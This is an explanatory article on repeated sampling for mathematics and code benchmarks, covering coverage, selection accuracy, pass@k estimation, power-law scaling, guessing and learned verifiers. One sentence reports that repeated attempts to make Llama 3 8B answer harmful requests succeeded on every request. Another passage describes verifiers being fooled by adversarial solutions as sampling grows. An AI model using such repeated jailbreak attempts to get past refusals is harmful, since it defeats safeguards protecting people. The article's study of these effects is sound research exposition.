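# Verifier accuracy as the limit on repeated sampling in mathematics and code

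## What does it mean to generate many answers and select one?

In repeated sampling, a language model attempts the same problem many times and a second procedure chooses which attempt to return. Researchers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, where an answer is usually either right or wrong. The model that writes the attempts is called the generator. Each complete attempt is a sample, or candidate, and N is the number of samples per problem. The verifier judges the candidates, and it can be another trained model, a suite of software tests, a program that checks formal proofs, or a person.

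A system that generates N candidate answers and selects one can fail because none of the candidates is correct, or because it selects an incorrect one when a correct one is available. Researchers measure these failures separately. The difference between the two measures grows with N, so a published success rate means little unless readers know which measure it reports.

### Drawing the samples

To write an attempt, the generator assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At temperature 1, it picks tokens with the probabilities it assigned. At any other temperature T above 0, the software first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes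 these to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature 0, the generator always picks the most probable token, so all N attempts are essentially identical and there is nothing to select from.

Repeated sampling needs a positive temperature. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used temperature 0 when the generator had one attempt and 0.7 when it had a hundred. In the simplest version, which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) examined in *Large Language Monkeys*, every attempt starts from the same prompt and has no access to the others. On software tasks, a single sample can be a whole working session in which the model searches a codebase, opens files and edits them over many turns.

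### Coverage and selection accuracy

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of the N samples is correct. Selection accuracy is the share of problems for which the one answer the system returns is correct. The selection gap is coverage minus selection accuracy at the same N. Suppose a system generates 50 samples for each of 200 problems. If 170 problems have at least one correct sample and the system returns a correct answer on 110, coverage is 85%, selection accuracy is 55% and the selection gap is 30 percentage points.

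Selection accuracy can never exceed coverage, since a selector can only return what the generator has produced. The two are equal if the verifier is always right. Such a verifier is called an oracle verifier, and in practice it is nearly always the benchmark's answer key or hidden tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe coverage as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best sample. They contrast this with an autocomplete tool, which has no tests for the code its user is about to write and should show only one suggestion.

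Chen and colleagues write pass@k for coverage with k samples, while Cobbe and colleagues write test@N. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general notation, n@k, for the share of problems solved when a system draws k samples and may submit n of them for grading. In this notation, k@k is coverage and 1@k is selection accuracy. The paper mostly uses 10@k, which lies between the two, because programming contests allow repeat submissions at a penalty.

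Estimating coverage takes some care. An experimenter who wants the figure for k samples could draw exactly k per problem and see whether any is right, but that result can swing a good deal from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead drew more samples than they needed (200 per problem, for values of k up to 100), counted the number c that were correct, and calculated for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

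where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. Averaging pass@k over the problems gives the coverage.

Suppose N is 10 and c is 2, so two of the ten samples are correct. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten samples, and 56 of them include only wrong samples, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.20 for one sample and 0.38 for two. For nine or ten samples it gives exactly 1, because only eight samples are wrong and any larger group must include a correct one.

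The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated experiments. Any particular k of the N samples are independent attempts, so if a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1−p)^k. Averaging over every possible group of k does not change this expected failure rate. Chen and colleagues show that substituting the observed success rate c/N for p in 1 − (1−p)^k underestimates coverage. The substitution amounts to drawing with replacement, so the same wrong sample can turn up several times in one group. With two correct samples in ten, it gives 0.67 for five samples, while the estimator gives 0.78. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a system for generating code in several programming languages, still uses Chen and colleagues' unbiased estimator unchanged.

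An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise for any one problem. If none of a problem's ten samples is correct, the estimate is zero at every k, even if the generator would solve the problem once in fifty tries.

### Ten candidates and several ways to choose

The selection rule matters even when the candidates stay the same. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the MATH benchmark with a problem about a boy who has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. How many different groups of two marbles can he choose? There are six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows, so the answer is 7. Forgetting the yellow pair gives 6, treating all six marbles as distinct gives 15, and allowing a matching pair in every colour gives 10.

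The ten attempts in the table are hypothetical. The last column shows each attempt's score from a learned scorer, a model trained to rate candidate answers. Scores here are between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the answer is more likely to be correct.

| Candidate | Final answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | no | 0.40 |
| 2 | 15 | no | 0.20 |
| 3 | 7 | yes | 0.81 |
| 4 | 6 | no | 0.30 |
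| 5 | 10 | no | 0.88 |
| 6 | 6 | no | 0.35 |
| 7 | 15 | no | 0.15 |
| 8 | 7 | yes | 0.74 |
| 9 | 6 | no | 0.25 |
| 10 | 15 | no | 0.10 |

Random choice returns a correct answer with probability 2/10, the same as pass@1. It is the natural baseline because if a selection rule does no better, the extra samples have not helped.

Majority voting ignores the scores and returns the most frequent final answer. In the marble problem, that is 6, which gets four votes while the correct answer gets two. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed this method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and called it self-consistency. They assumed that different sound lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. This assumption fails in the marble problem because forgetting the yellow pair is an easy mistake to repeat. Voting also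 requires answers that can be compared for equality. Two correct programs may share almost no code, so voting on their text is useless, and Li and colleagues instead grouped programs into clusters before deciding which to submit.

Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score, here candidate 5, whose answer of 10 is wrong. The scorer still ranks each of the two correct candidates above seven of the eight wrong ones, so it gets 14 of the 16 comparisons between a correct and a wrong candidate right. But best-of-N uses only the top of the ranking, so it fails whenever even one wrong candidate scores above all the correct ones.

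A score-weighted vote adds up the scores of the candidates that give each answer. The answer 7 totals 0.81 + 0.74 = 1.55, compared with 1.30 for the four candidates that give 6, 0.88 for the one that gives 10, and 0.45 for the three that give 15. The system returns 7, the correct answer, by a thin margin. If the scorer had given each correct candidate 0.60, their total would have been 1.20 and the wrong answer 6 would have won.

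The remaining kind of verifier accepts or rejects each candidate instead of scoring it. Li and colleagues, for instance, discard programs that fail the example tests printed in the problem statement. A scorer becomes such a check once it has a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 accepts candidates 3, 5 and 8, and the system must still choose among them. A random pick is right two times in three, and a majority vote returns 7. If no candidate passes, the system can decline to answer, which voting and best-of-N do not allow without an added threshold.

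On this problem, majority voting and best-of-N fail, the weighted vote succeeds, and the outcome of the accept-or-reject check depends on the step that follows it. Coverage counts the problem as solved whatever the system returns, because the pool contains candidates 3 and 8, which are correct.

### Two kinds of error in a check

A false positive is a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct candidate that it rejects. With the cut-off at 0.5, candidate 5 is a false positive and there are no false negatives. Raising the cut-off to 0.78 rejects candidate 8, which becomes a false negative, but still accepts candidate 5. At 0.85 the verifier accepts only candidate 5, so the stricter cut-off has made the output worse.

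The false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that a verifier accepts. At the first cut-off it is 1/8, or 12.5%. The precision of a check is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, here 2/3. The two figures have different denominators, and a check with a low false positive rate can still have poor precision if most of the pool is wrong. (Brown and colleagues use the word precision more loosely, for the ability to identify correct samples in a collection, which is closer to selection accuracy.)

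Accepting an incorrect candidate can do more harm than rejecting a correct one. If the verifier rejects one correct candidate but accepts another, the system may lose nothing. But the system may select a false positive over the correct candidates, and it will return the false positive if no other candidate passes.

Software tests produce both errors. A program may pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. Brown and colleagues also describe problems that have several correct outputs but tests that accept only one, so a correct program can fail. In mathematics, Cobbe and colleagues label a solution correct if its final answer is correct, but they point out that flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right number. An attempt that arrived at 7 marble pairs through two mistakes that cancel out would match the answer key.

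### The benchmarks and their answer keys

A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with an agreed method of grading, and a handful of them recur throughout research on repeated sampling. Three of these consist of mathematics problems with a known final answer:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take between two and eight steps of elementary arithmetic.
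- MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, and the grading software compares the answer in a marked box with the key after allowing for equivalent notation.
- HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, a contest for strong high-school students whose recent rounds serve as a harder test.

Three more consist of programming tasks, which hidden tests grade:

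- CodeContests, from Li and colleagues, collects problems from programming competitions, where a program must produce the right output for inputs it has not seen.
- LiveCodeBench, which *LiveCodeBench* (2024) introduced, keeps adding new coding problems in order to limit contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data.
- SWE-bench, from Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, has 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, and a proposed change counts as a solution only if it passes tests tied to the original fix and leaves existing behaviour intact.

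SWE-bench also has two smaller versions that are often used. Lite contains 300 of the more self-contained tasks. Verified contains 500 tasks that professional developers screened, partly because some of the original tests were so specific that they could reject correct solutions (*UTBoost*, 2025).

MiniF2F consists of 488 competition-level statements that people translated by hand into formal languages, as *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) describes. A proof checker such as Lean mechanically verifies every step of a candidate proof.

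Not all of these grading methods are available outside the benchmark. Anyone with a formal statement of a new theorem can use the same proof checker to check proofs of it. A developer may have tests for existing behaviour, but seldom has the ones that would confirm a fix nobody has written yet. To calculate coverage on GSM8K or MATH, the experimenter compares all N final answers with an answer key and records a success if any of them matches. Someone who gives a deployed system a new mathematics problem has no such key, because they don't yet know the answer.

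Coverage on a mathematics benchmark therefore describes the pool of candidates and sets an upper limit on the accuracy of any selector choosing from it. In the marble example, the experimenter knows that candidates 3 and 8 are correct because the answer key lists 7. A user without the key has ten attempts with four different answers, and the most common answer is wrong.

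## Why does coverage keep rising as samples are added?

Coverage cannot fall as N grows, because adding samples never removes a correct one. How fast it rises depends mainly on how much the problems vary in difficulty. On mathematics benchmarks, it also depends on how often the generator reaches the right number by luck.

### From one problem to a whole benchmark

If the generator solves a problem with probability p per sample, coverage after N samples is 1 − (1−p)^N, so each extra sample multiplies the chance of total failure by 1−p. At p = 0.25, this chance halves about every two and a half samples and is 6% after ten. A benchmark of only such problems would have 94% coverage at N = 10.

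Real benchmarks mix easy problems with hard ones. Suppose instead that p is 0.5 on half of the problems and 0.001 on the other half. The average success rate is still about 0.25, so coverage with one sample hardly changes. But ten samples solve nearly all of the easy half and almost none of the hard half, and after that, coverage climbs slowly.

| Samples per problem | Coverage if every p is 0.25 | Coverage if half are 0.5 and half 0.001 |
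|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 94% | 50% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 55% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 82% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The mixed benchmark needs about 2,200 samples to reach the 94% that the uniform one reaches with ten.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this holds in general. For a given average success rate and two or more samples, any spread in difficulty lowers coverage. This is because (1−p)^N is a convex function of p, so making some problems harder raises the average chance that all N samples fail by more than making others equally easier lowers it. In their analysis of the samples that Brown and colleagues released, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 0.27 on MATH problems. If every problem had that rate, ten samples would give 96% coverage, but the measured coverage was 82.9% even with a hundred samples.

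The formula also assumes that attempts at the same problem are independent, which seems safe. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions in which a smaller Llama model attempted each of 500 MATH problems 256 times. The model's success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions, so the slow rise in coverage comes from differences between problems.

### Coverage with up to 10,000 samples

In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured coverage over a very wide range of N by having Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct each attempt every problem 10,000 times. They used 128 random test problems each from GSM8K and MATH, 130 formal theorems from MiniF2F and 140 programming problems from CodeContests. The models are now old, but later researchers still reanalyse the samples.

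Coverage rose smoothly on all four benchmarks. On MATH, the smaller model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% (126 of 128 problems) with 10,000. The accuracy of the answers selected from those samples hardly changed. With enough attempts, both models exceeded the single-attempt score of GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time.

Some of the steepest rises came from the weakest models. Coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, or about ten of 140 problems, for Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. It rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH for Pythia-160M, a research model with 160 million parameters. But none of the eight Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, solved a CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code.

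More samples from a small model can also be a better use of computing power than fewer from a large one. With the same amount of computation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F. On CodeContests, the larger model was almost always the better choice.

### Where the power law comes from

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula fits most of their curves:

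c = exp(a k^b)

Here c is coverage, k is the number of samples, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. Both constants are negative, since coverage is below 1 and rises with k. The logarithm of coverage is a power law in k, so every tenfold increase in samples shrinks its magnitude by the same factor.

Pythia-160M's published coverage on MATH is 0.27% with one sample and 57% with 10,000. The curve exp(ak^b), where k is the number of samples, passes through both points when a = −5.9 and b = −0.26. It gives coverage of about 4% at ten samples, 16% at 100 and 36% at 1,000, so each of the last two tenfold increases in samples adds about 20 points. A curve of this form does not fit every model and task well, and the fit was poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F.

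A power law is puzzling because the chance of failure on each problem falls exponentially with the number of samples. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained it by how p, the success rate of a single sample, is distributed across the benchmark. After k samples, the generator has probably solved the problems whose p is well above 1/k and probably not those whose p is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/k, so does the unsolved share.

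In their theorem, the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like C p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants and b is the exponent in the earlier formula with its sign reversed. For large k, the negative logarithm of coverage then approaches C Γ(b) k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(b) is a constant. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k+1). Reducing that share to 1% takes 99 samples, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 999. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, that a power law in coverage implies a power-law tail of very hard problems.

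A smaller b means a heavier tail, so coverage rises more slowly. Bay and Yearick point out that under a power law, each halving of the unsolved share multiplies the number of samples needed by 2^(1/b), which is about ten at b = 0.3. On a single problem, each halving of the chance that it remains unsolved takes only a fixed number of extra samples.

The data support this explanation. In the Pythia samples for 128 MATH problems, Schaeffer and colleagues found exponential improvement on individual problems and a heavy tail of very low success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues also explain an exception. When researchers repeatedly tried to get models to answer harmful requests, the success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. The attacks worked on every request within the budget, so there was no tail of nearly impossible cases to slow the average down. *Don't Let Gains FADE*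 (2026) restates both cases as a single theorem, which shows that if the density of problems vanishes fast enough near p = 0, the unsolved share falls faster than any power of k.

How the exponent varies between models is less clear. Brown and colleagues found that the curves for one model family overlap when shifted horizontally on a logarithmic axis, which implies that a weaker model needs a constant multiple of a stronger model's samples to reach the same coverage. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) instead reports that curves on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, get steeper as training computation grows. The two studies used different models, and neither pattern necessarily holds for all models.

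### Predicting coverage beyond the samples

Researchers can extend a fitted curve to predict coverage at a larger k than anyone has sampled. Schaeffer and colleagues propose instead estimating the distribution of success rates and calculating the curve from it. In tests on synthetic data, their method's relative error in the exponent was about a tenth of that from fitting the curve directly.

However, the samples alone do not determine how much further coverage will rise. According to *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026), n samples per problem identify only n features of the distribution of p (the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ), even on a benchmark with unlimited problems. Suppose the average success rate is 25% with one sample per problem. If every p is 0.25, a second sample would raise coverage to 44%. If the generator always solves a quarter of the problems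 and never solves the rest, coverage would stay at 25% however many samples are added. Taking more samples per problem narrows the range of possibilities but does not reduce it to one. The paper recommends publishing the full range of predictions compatible with the data next to any forecast.

Coverage levels off below 100% if p is exactly zero for some problems. No finite number of samples can show that p is exactly zero rather than tiny.

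### How much of the rise is lucky guessing?

The mathematics above counts a correct final answer the same way whether the generator solved the problem or guessed. MATH problems often share the same few answers, so a generator that tries thousands of times may hit the correct one without solving the problem. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) tested this with a baseline that ignores the problem and always guesses the k most common answers in the MATH training set.

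The comparison used the same 128 MATH problems and the first thousand samples per problem from the 2024 model outputs. The baseline, a list of a thousand common answers, covered 73% of the problems, more than any Pythia model did. Even with 10,000 samples, Pythia-160M covered only 57%.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because the list never repeats an answer and a model often does. A model could score lower than the list and still reason correctly some of the time. So Yona and colleagues also read ten Pythia-12B solutions that ended in the right answer, and found wrong reasoning in nine. In a problem about how far a cyclist has ridden when he meets a friend, the model derived 10 = 4x and then concluded that x = 5, which matched the answer key.

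Stronger models did much better than guessing. Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97% of the problems with a thousand samples, so it solved most of the 27% that the list missed. But a mixture of ten samples from the model and 990 guesses from the list reached 91%. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that models either find an answer quickly or can do little better than guess. This seems somewhat too strong, since a thousand samples from the model solved about two-thirds of the problems that the mixture missed.

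Brown and colleagues had checked the reasoning themselves, with a more favourable result. They graded 105 Llama-3-8B-Instruct solutions to GSM8K problems, three per problem, whose final answers all matched the answer key. The reasoning was sound in 96 of them, or 91%.

| Share of samples correct on the problem | Solutions graded | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 15 | 11 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 |
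| 25–75% | 30 | 28 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 |

Three of the failures in the top row come from a problem with a mistake in its answer key. The man in the problem loses an average of $3.50 a race, but the key lists $3. The smaller Llama model sometimes gave the key's wrong answer and so received credit. The 70-billion-parameter model never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only GSM8K problem in the sample that it failed to "solve".

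The two checks are compatible because they concern different models and benchmarks. GSM8K is much easier than MATH. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 77% of GSM8K problems on an average attempt, against 27% of MATH problems. Yona and colleagues left GSM8K out because about ten samples already give high coverage on it. The graded solutions include only five problems with a success rate below 10%, and such problems matter most for coverage at large N. The hand-grading shows that a competent model usually reasons its way to a correct answer on easy problems, but it can't show how a weak model's coverage rises from 0.27% to 57% on harder ones.

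This objection applies less to programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests and can't do that by guessing a number. Gemma-2B's rise to 7.1% on CodeContests is smaller than Pythia-160M's rise on MATH, but it's better evidence of ability. The Pythia models' zero scores on CodeContests are consistent with some of their MATH answers being lucky guesses, although a lack of code in their training would also explain the zeros.

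### Coverage of reasoning models

Since 2025, most measurements of coverage have concerned reasoning models, which write out a long line of thought before answering. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared several such models with their base models, the versions before this training. The trained models had higher coverage with one sample, but the base models overtook them as N grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the coverage of a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points higher than that of its trained version at 128 samples.

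The formula for coverage shows how an untrained model can overtake a trained one as samples are added. Suppose an untrained model solves every problem with probability 0.1, and training produces a model that solves 70% of the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest. With one sample, the trained model's expected coverage is 63% and the untrained model's is 10%. But the trained model can't get past 70%, and the untrained model overtakes it at the twelfth sample. By 2026 researchers called this pattern coverage shrinkage. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes it as an improvement with one sample that often coincides with a decline at larger N. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the whole coverage curve from 1 to 256 samples.

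Guessing complicates this comparison too. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) argues that with numerical answers, coverage at large N increasingly reflects the number of tries. It proposes counting a problem only if the model solves it with a minimum level of reliability. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) keeps the usual definition of coverage but requires sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. Under that rule, a trained 32-billion-parameter model had higher coverage than its untrained version at every N up to 1,024.

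Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand. On GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, the untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On similarly hard problems from AIME 2024, an American competition for high-school students, the figures were five of six (leaving out one ambiguous case) and four of six. These samples are small, but coverage requires only one sound solution per problem. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions by having another language model judge the reasoning, so their result depends on that model's judgments, which they spot-checked by hand. The disagreement remains unresolved. Evidence from programming would be the most useful, but it is mixed. Yue and colleagues report the same crossover there, while Wen and colleagues cite a study in which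 the trained model kept its lead on LiveCodeBench.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, largely avoids the guessing problem because most answers are large integers or complicated expressions. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, had GPT-5 make 32 attempts at each of 290 problems in the three lower tiers. It also analysed 16 attempts by ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web.

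| Samples per problem | GPT-5 coverage | ChatGPT Agent coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

The first doubling of samples added 5.4 percentage points to GPT-5's coverage, and the last added only 1.5. Epoch AI guessed that coverage would level off below 50%. To check this, it picked ten unsolved problems and had GPT-5 attempt each another hundred times, without success. This rules out the possibility that GPT-5 can solve many of the remaining problems once in fifty tries, but it might still solve many of them at much lower rates. Epoch gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time, for a success rate of 1 in 1,024. If all ten problems were like that, there would still be a 38% chance that all thousand extra attempts failed.

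Epoch AI pooled attempts from every model it had tried, found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once, and estimated the limit for those models at about 70%. Later models soon solved problems that earlier ones had not. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that all models together had solved 13 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, before GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in a single run, four of them for the first time. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, ten runs of GPT-5.4 then covered 38% of Tier 4, the same share that the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro solved.

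Errors in the benchmark also lowered the 2025 figures. Epoch had allowed for mistakes in up to 10% of the problems, but its June 2026 revision corrected 135 problems and removed twelve, according to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog. If a problem's answer key is wrong, correct answers are marked wrong however many samples are drawn, so some of GPT-5's apparent limit may have come from errors in the key. The same blog reports that the two leading models score about 87% on the revised three lower tiers, well above the limit Epoch had estimated for all the 2025 models combined.

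## How well do trained verifiers and reward models pick the correct sample?

A deployed system has no answer key, but its developers can train a second model on many correct and incorrect solutions to other problems and use it to judge new samples. In 2021 this worked well on grade-school mathematics, up to a few hundred samples per problem. In a 2024 test with a general-purpose reward model, samples beyond the first hundred brought almost no benefit. Scoring models published in 2026 choose more accurately, but the evidence for them comes from pools of 16 or 64 samples.

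### Training a verifier on GSM8K

Cobbe and colleagues started from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, in versions with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They used about 7,500 GSM8K problems for training and kept another thousand for testing. The training had three steps:

1. They trained a generator on the worked solutions for two epochs, meaning two passes through the data.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and they labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer.
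3. They trained a separate model, the verifier, for one epoch to predict these labels.

The second step yields about 750,000 labelled solutions without any grading by hand. The first step stops training early because the generator's coverage with 100 samples peaked within the first few epochs and then fell, even as its single attempts kept improving. The generator had become overconfident, so its solutions varied less.

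The verifier is a language model with one extra output, which predicts after every token the probability that the solution is correct. It starts as a copy of the generator. The target for every token is 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the target. The ideal prediction at any point is therefore the share of continuations from there that end in the right answer.

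In one GSM8K problem, a kennel keeps three German shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms of food a day, and two bulldogs, which each eat 3 kilograms. The task is to find how much food the kennel needs for a week, which is 147 kilograms. A solution that has only restated the question may still end up right or wrong, so a verifier should ideally predict the generator's usual success rate on the problem. If the next line multiplies 5 kilograms by seven days but not by the three shepherds, the predicted chance of success should drop.

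Cobbe and colleagues also trained a verifier that judged only finished solutions. It learned faster at first but soon overfitted, improving on the training data while getting worse on new problems. They suspect that predicting after every token pushes the verifier to follow the reasoning instead of memorising answers. With dropout, however, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the verifier for finished solutions did about as well as the one that predicts after every token. Both are outcome reward models because they are trained on labels for whole solutions, whereas a process reward model learns to judge individual steps.

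At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With the full training set, a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a single attempt by the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues equate this gain with a roughly 30-fold increase in model size. On the kennel problem, the large model counted only one dog of each breed and answered 56, but the small system returned a correct solution. With small training sets the verifier did not help, probably because it memorised the correct answers before it learned anything more general.

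Using the small model with a verifier reduces model size but not computation. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so generating 100 solutions with the small model takes about 3.4 times as much computation as generating one with the large model. Scoring them with a verifier the same size as the small model doubles that to about seven times.

### More samples, worse answers

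The 6-billion-parameter verifier's selection accuracy rose until it had 400 solutions per problem to choose from, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest this happens because a larger search is more likely to turn up "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", a risk that eventually outweighs the benefit of having more correct solutions in the pool. If one solution in a thousand is wrong but scores higher than any correct solution, a pool of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one, and a pool of 3,200 has a 96% chance. Researchers now call this kind of decline overoptimization.

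The verifier was also trained on 100 solutions per problem, so its training data included few examples of very rare mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues report the decline only for the smaller model, and their results do not show whether a larger verifier would have peaked later.

A vote among the highest-scoring solutions improved the results further. With 100 samples, a vote among the top three to five worked best, and with 3,200 samples, the best number was about 30. In the earlier marble problem, the highest-scoring candidate was wrong but the next two were correct, so a vote among the top three would have returned the right answer. A single wrong solution can't win such a vote unless other high-scoring solutions reach the same answer. But the best share of samples to include fell from 3–5% to about 1% as the pool grew, so selection still depended mostly on the verifier's ranking.

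### How a small verifier can judge a large generator

Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verification remained effective even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. They took this as a sign that the verifier often uses "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones, rather than checking the reasoning thoroughly.

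This reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A larger generator produces more correct solutions, which makes it easier for any verifier to pick one. Checking a solution may also take less ability than writing one, in which case a small model could check solutions properly.

One of the published examples looks like a shallow judgment. Jeff and Brad divide $100, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, so the correct answer is that Jeff gets $80. The small system returned a solution in which Brad gets $100 and Jeff gets $400. The multiplication is right and the wording is normal, but $400 is more than there was to divide. The paper prints only the selected solution, so the verifier may have had nothing better to choose from. In another hand-picked example, the verifier gave a low score to a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning. A verifier that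 had learned only to recognise correct answers would have given it a high score.

### A plateau at about a hundred samples

By 2024, researchers could download reward models instead of training a verifier for each generator. Brown and colleagues tested one of these, ArmoRM, on the 10,000 samples per problem they had used to measure coverage on GSM8K and MATH. ArmoRM has 8 billion parameters and scored highly on the reasoning section of RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models. They compared majority voting, best-of-N with ArmoRM's scores, and a vote weighted by those scores. For each value of N, they averaged the results over 100 random subsets of that size.

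All three methods improved at first and then levelled off, while coverage kept rising. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. Its second row gives the largest improvement by any method between 100 and 10,000 samples.

| | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.44% |
| Selection accuracy, largest improvement | 40.50% | 41.41% |
| Selection gap | 42.4 points | 57.0 points |

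Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 produced a correct candidate for about 20 more of the 128 problems, but the system returned a correct answer to only about one more. A single random sample is correct 27% of the time. Selection closed 24% of the gap between that rate and coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct candidate) with 100 samples, and 20% with 10,000.

These figures come from the December 2024 version of the paper and differ from those in earlier versions. The abstract puts the start of the plateau at several hundred samples, while the results section puts it at around 100. The difference matters little here, since the largest gain after the first 100 samples was less than one percentage point.

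Majority voting stops improving because rare correct solutions don't change which answer is most common. Best-of-N could in principle keep improving, because it needs only one correct candidate out of 10,000 if that candidate receives the highest score. ArmoRM evidently did not score such candidates highest often enough.

Some of the 57-point gap comes from lucky guesses, which a scorer that evaluates the reasoning should reject. But the scorers' performance also levelled off on GSM8K, where most of the correct answers had sound reasoning.

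### Was ArmoRM the wrong scorer?

ArmoRM is a general model of human preferences, so it may reward clear formatting or a confident explanation even when the final answer is wrong. A verifier trained on labelled mathematics might have kept improving for much longer, so the plateau may not apply to learned scorers in general.

Both studies used GSM8K, so they can be roughly compared, although their generators differed. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained on the generator's own solutions improved up to 400 samples and then got worse, whereas ArmoRM's selections levelled off at around 100. This suggests that specialised training helps, though it did not remove the limit. The objection therefore weakens the 2024 result as a measure of how well a learned scorer can do, but the result is still evidence that scorers fail to keep up with coverage.

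Another weakness of the test is that its models are old. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered without the long reasoning that later models produce, and ArmoRM scored each solution in a single pass without writing out any analysis. More recent work has changed both the generators and the scorers.

### Scoring all the candidates together

Most learned scorers score each candidate separately. This discards information, since an answer is more credible if other attempts reached it by different methods. Majority voting uses only the number of matching answers. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a scorer that uses both the content of each candidate and the agreement among candidates.

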